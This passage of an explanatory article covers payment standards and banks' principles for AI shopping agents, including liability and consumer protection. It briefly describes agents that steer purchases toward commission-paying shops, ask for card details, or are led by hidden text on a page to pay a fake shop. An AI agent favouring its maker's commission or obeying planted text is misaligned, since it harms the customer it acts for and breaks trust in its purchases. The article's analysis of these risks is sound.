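AP2 is meant to limit what agents can do without requiring anyone to trust them, and it lets shops and wallets decide which agents to accept. The card networks put more weight on identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay recognises and authenticates agents, according to Westpac NZ (2026). Westpac reported in February that the system had launched in the US and been piloted in Australia, the UAE and Latin America. Agent Pay issues "agentic tokens" that let companies apply controls to each transaction, and Mastercard says retailers get an audit trail they can use in disputes.

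eCommerceNews Australia reports that Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets banks test payments started by agents in a controlled environment, using Visa's tokens, identity checks and transaction controls. The programme is partly about how customers can keep control over consent and spending limits. Visa lists ING among its Australian partners, and ASB Bank has joined in New Zealand, according to *Visa expands agentic commerce testing with NZ banks* (Mitchell, 2026).

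Authenticating agents would help a bank tell a customer's agent from a thief, but it would not help the bank detect that a genuine agent had picked the trail shoe. A payment system could use both methods, and Mastercard is contributing to FIDO's work on verifying what consumers intend. EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards, published its own draft framework on 1 September. The framework also covers how to establish that a consumer gave an agent authority to buy, so shops may have to support more than one way of doing this.

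### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Its five principles are transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The banks present them as a basis for discussion and plan another paper on how to apply them, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

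Under the transparency principle, a provider would make clear that an agent is involved, whom it acts for and how it decides, including whether any options are sponsored. The banks worry that an agent might favour products that earn its provider a higher commission or take less computing to find. Checking an order against the mandate can't reveal this. If the runner's agent buys a pair for $118 from a shop that pays commission, when another shop on its list sells the same pair for $109, the order still meets every condition.

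Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) lists two payment practices by agents that the banks also consider risky: asking customers for their card details and typing them straight into websites, and steering customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks' safety principle calls for consumers to control what they have authorised and for companies to work together against fraud.

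The banks want each company to receive only the data it needs and to ask for consent before using or sharing more. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want an auditable record from the customer's instruction to the result. That would fill the gap in AP2, which doesn't require anyone to keep the runner's original words. But the two aims conflict if she writes, "Buy these before my hospital appointment on Friday," because the record would include a medical detail that the companies don't need. AP2 partly solves this by showing the items to the shop and the amount to the credential provider, and joining the two records only in a dispute. The original instruction could similarly stay sealed until somebody complains.

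The banks call the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", as PYMNTS quotes them. They want everyone involved in a purchase to take part in resolving disputes, with the loss falling where the risk or error entered. For the shoes, that might mean:

| What went wrong | Who introduced the error |
|---|---|
| The credential provider released a token for $125 | The credential provider |
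| The shop sent size 43 | The shop |
| The agent bought the wrong colour, and its maker's software had ignored the mandate | The agent's maker, and the shop if it skipped its own check |
| The agent put the trail shoe in the mandate, and the runner approved it | Disputed |

In the last row, the agent's maker could point to the runner's signature, and she could reply that the maker's agent wrote the terms. The maker is better placed to prevent the mistake because it can improve the agent and the screen for all its customers. The banks' principle does not settle how much weight her approval should carry, but it would still be more generous to customers than the terms of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, neither of which signed the paper.

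### What the banks stand to gain

The choice principle opposes forcing people to use a particular wallet, restricting agents' access to platforms without good reason, and charging rival providers more. This could help shoppers, and it would also protect banks from losing customers to technology companies that own both the agent and the wallet. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the commentator Crone predicts that ChatGPT's finance features will take banks' business because "the one who enrolls is the one who controls". NatWest argues in its own research that trusted institutions will become more important as people delegate more to AI, a conclusion that serves its interests as a bank.

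The paper defines agentic commerce as payments between consumers and merchants. This excludes agents that move savings to accounts with higher interest, which is where banks could lose the most. Bank of America signed the paper, which warns against restricting agents' access to platforms, while it was limiting agents' access to its customers' deposits. The bank can argue that security justifies its restrictions, but the principles do not specify who decides whether a restriction is justified.

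The banks may also have limited influence over what gets built. Pizzolato (2026) observes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that fintechs and payment companies are already moving ahead with the technology.

### Proposals from regulators and consumer advocates

Public authorities could make some of these ideas binding, though their proposals are less developed. The UK Treasury is consulting on payment rules that would cover payments by AI agents and move more of the detailed requirements into the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator could then update those requirements more easily as agents change.

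Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should require agents to have a verified identity, much as financial firms must check who their customers are. This would go further than the six banks' voluntary disclosure. A seller of fraudulent agents could ignore a voluntary principle, but a bank could refuse payments from an agent without the required identity. However, a compulsory register might shut out small developers and people who run their own agents, depending on the cost of joining.

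The National Consumer Law Center departs furthest from the banks' approach by calling for the sending and receiving institutions to share fraud losses. If the runner had let her agent buy from any shop and pay by bank transfer, hidden text could have led it to send $118 to a fake shop. Under the six banks' principle, somebody would first have to establish whether the error came from the agent's maker, the wallet or another company. Under a rule like the UK's, she would get her money back and the sending and receiving banks would pay $59 each, provided the rule covered a deceived agent.

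Banks could reasonably object that this makes them pay for a weakness in an AI company's software and gives the AI company less reason to fix it. A regulator could address this by having the banks refund the customer promptly and then recover the money from whoever introduced the error. Mandates would suit the recovery step well, because the companies would use them to settle which of them owes the money, not to decide whether the runner should have read her screen more carefully.
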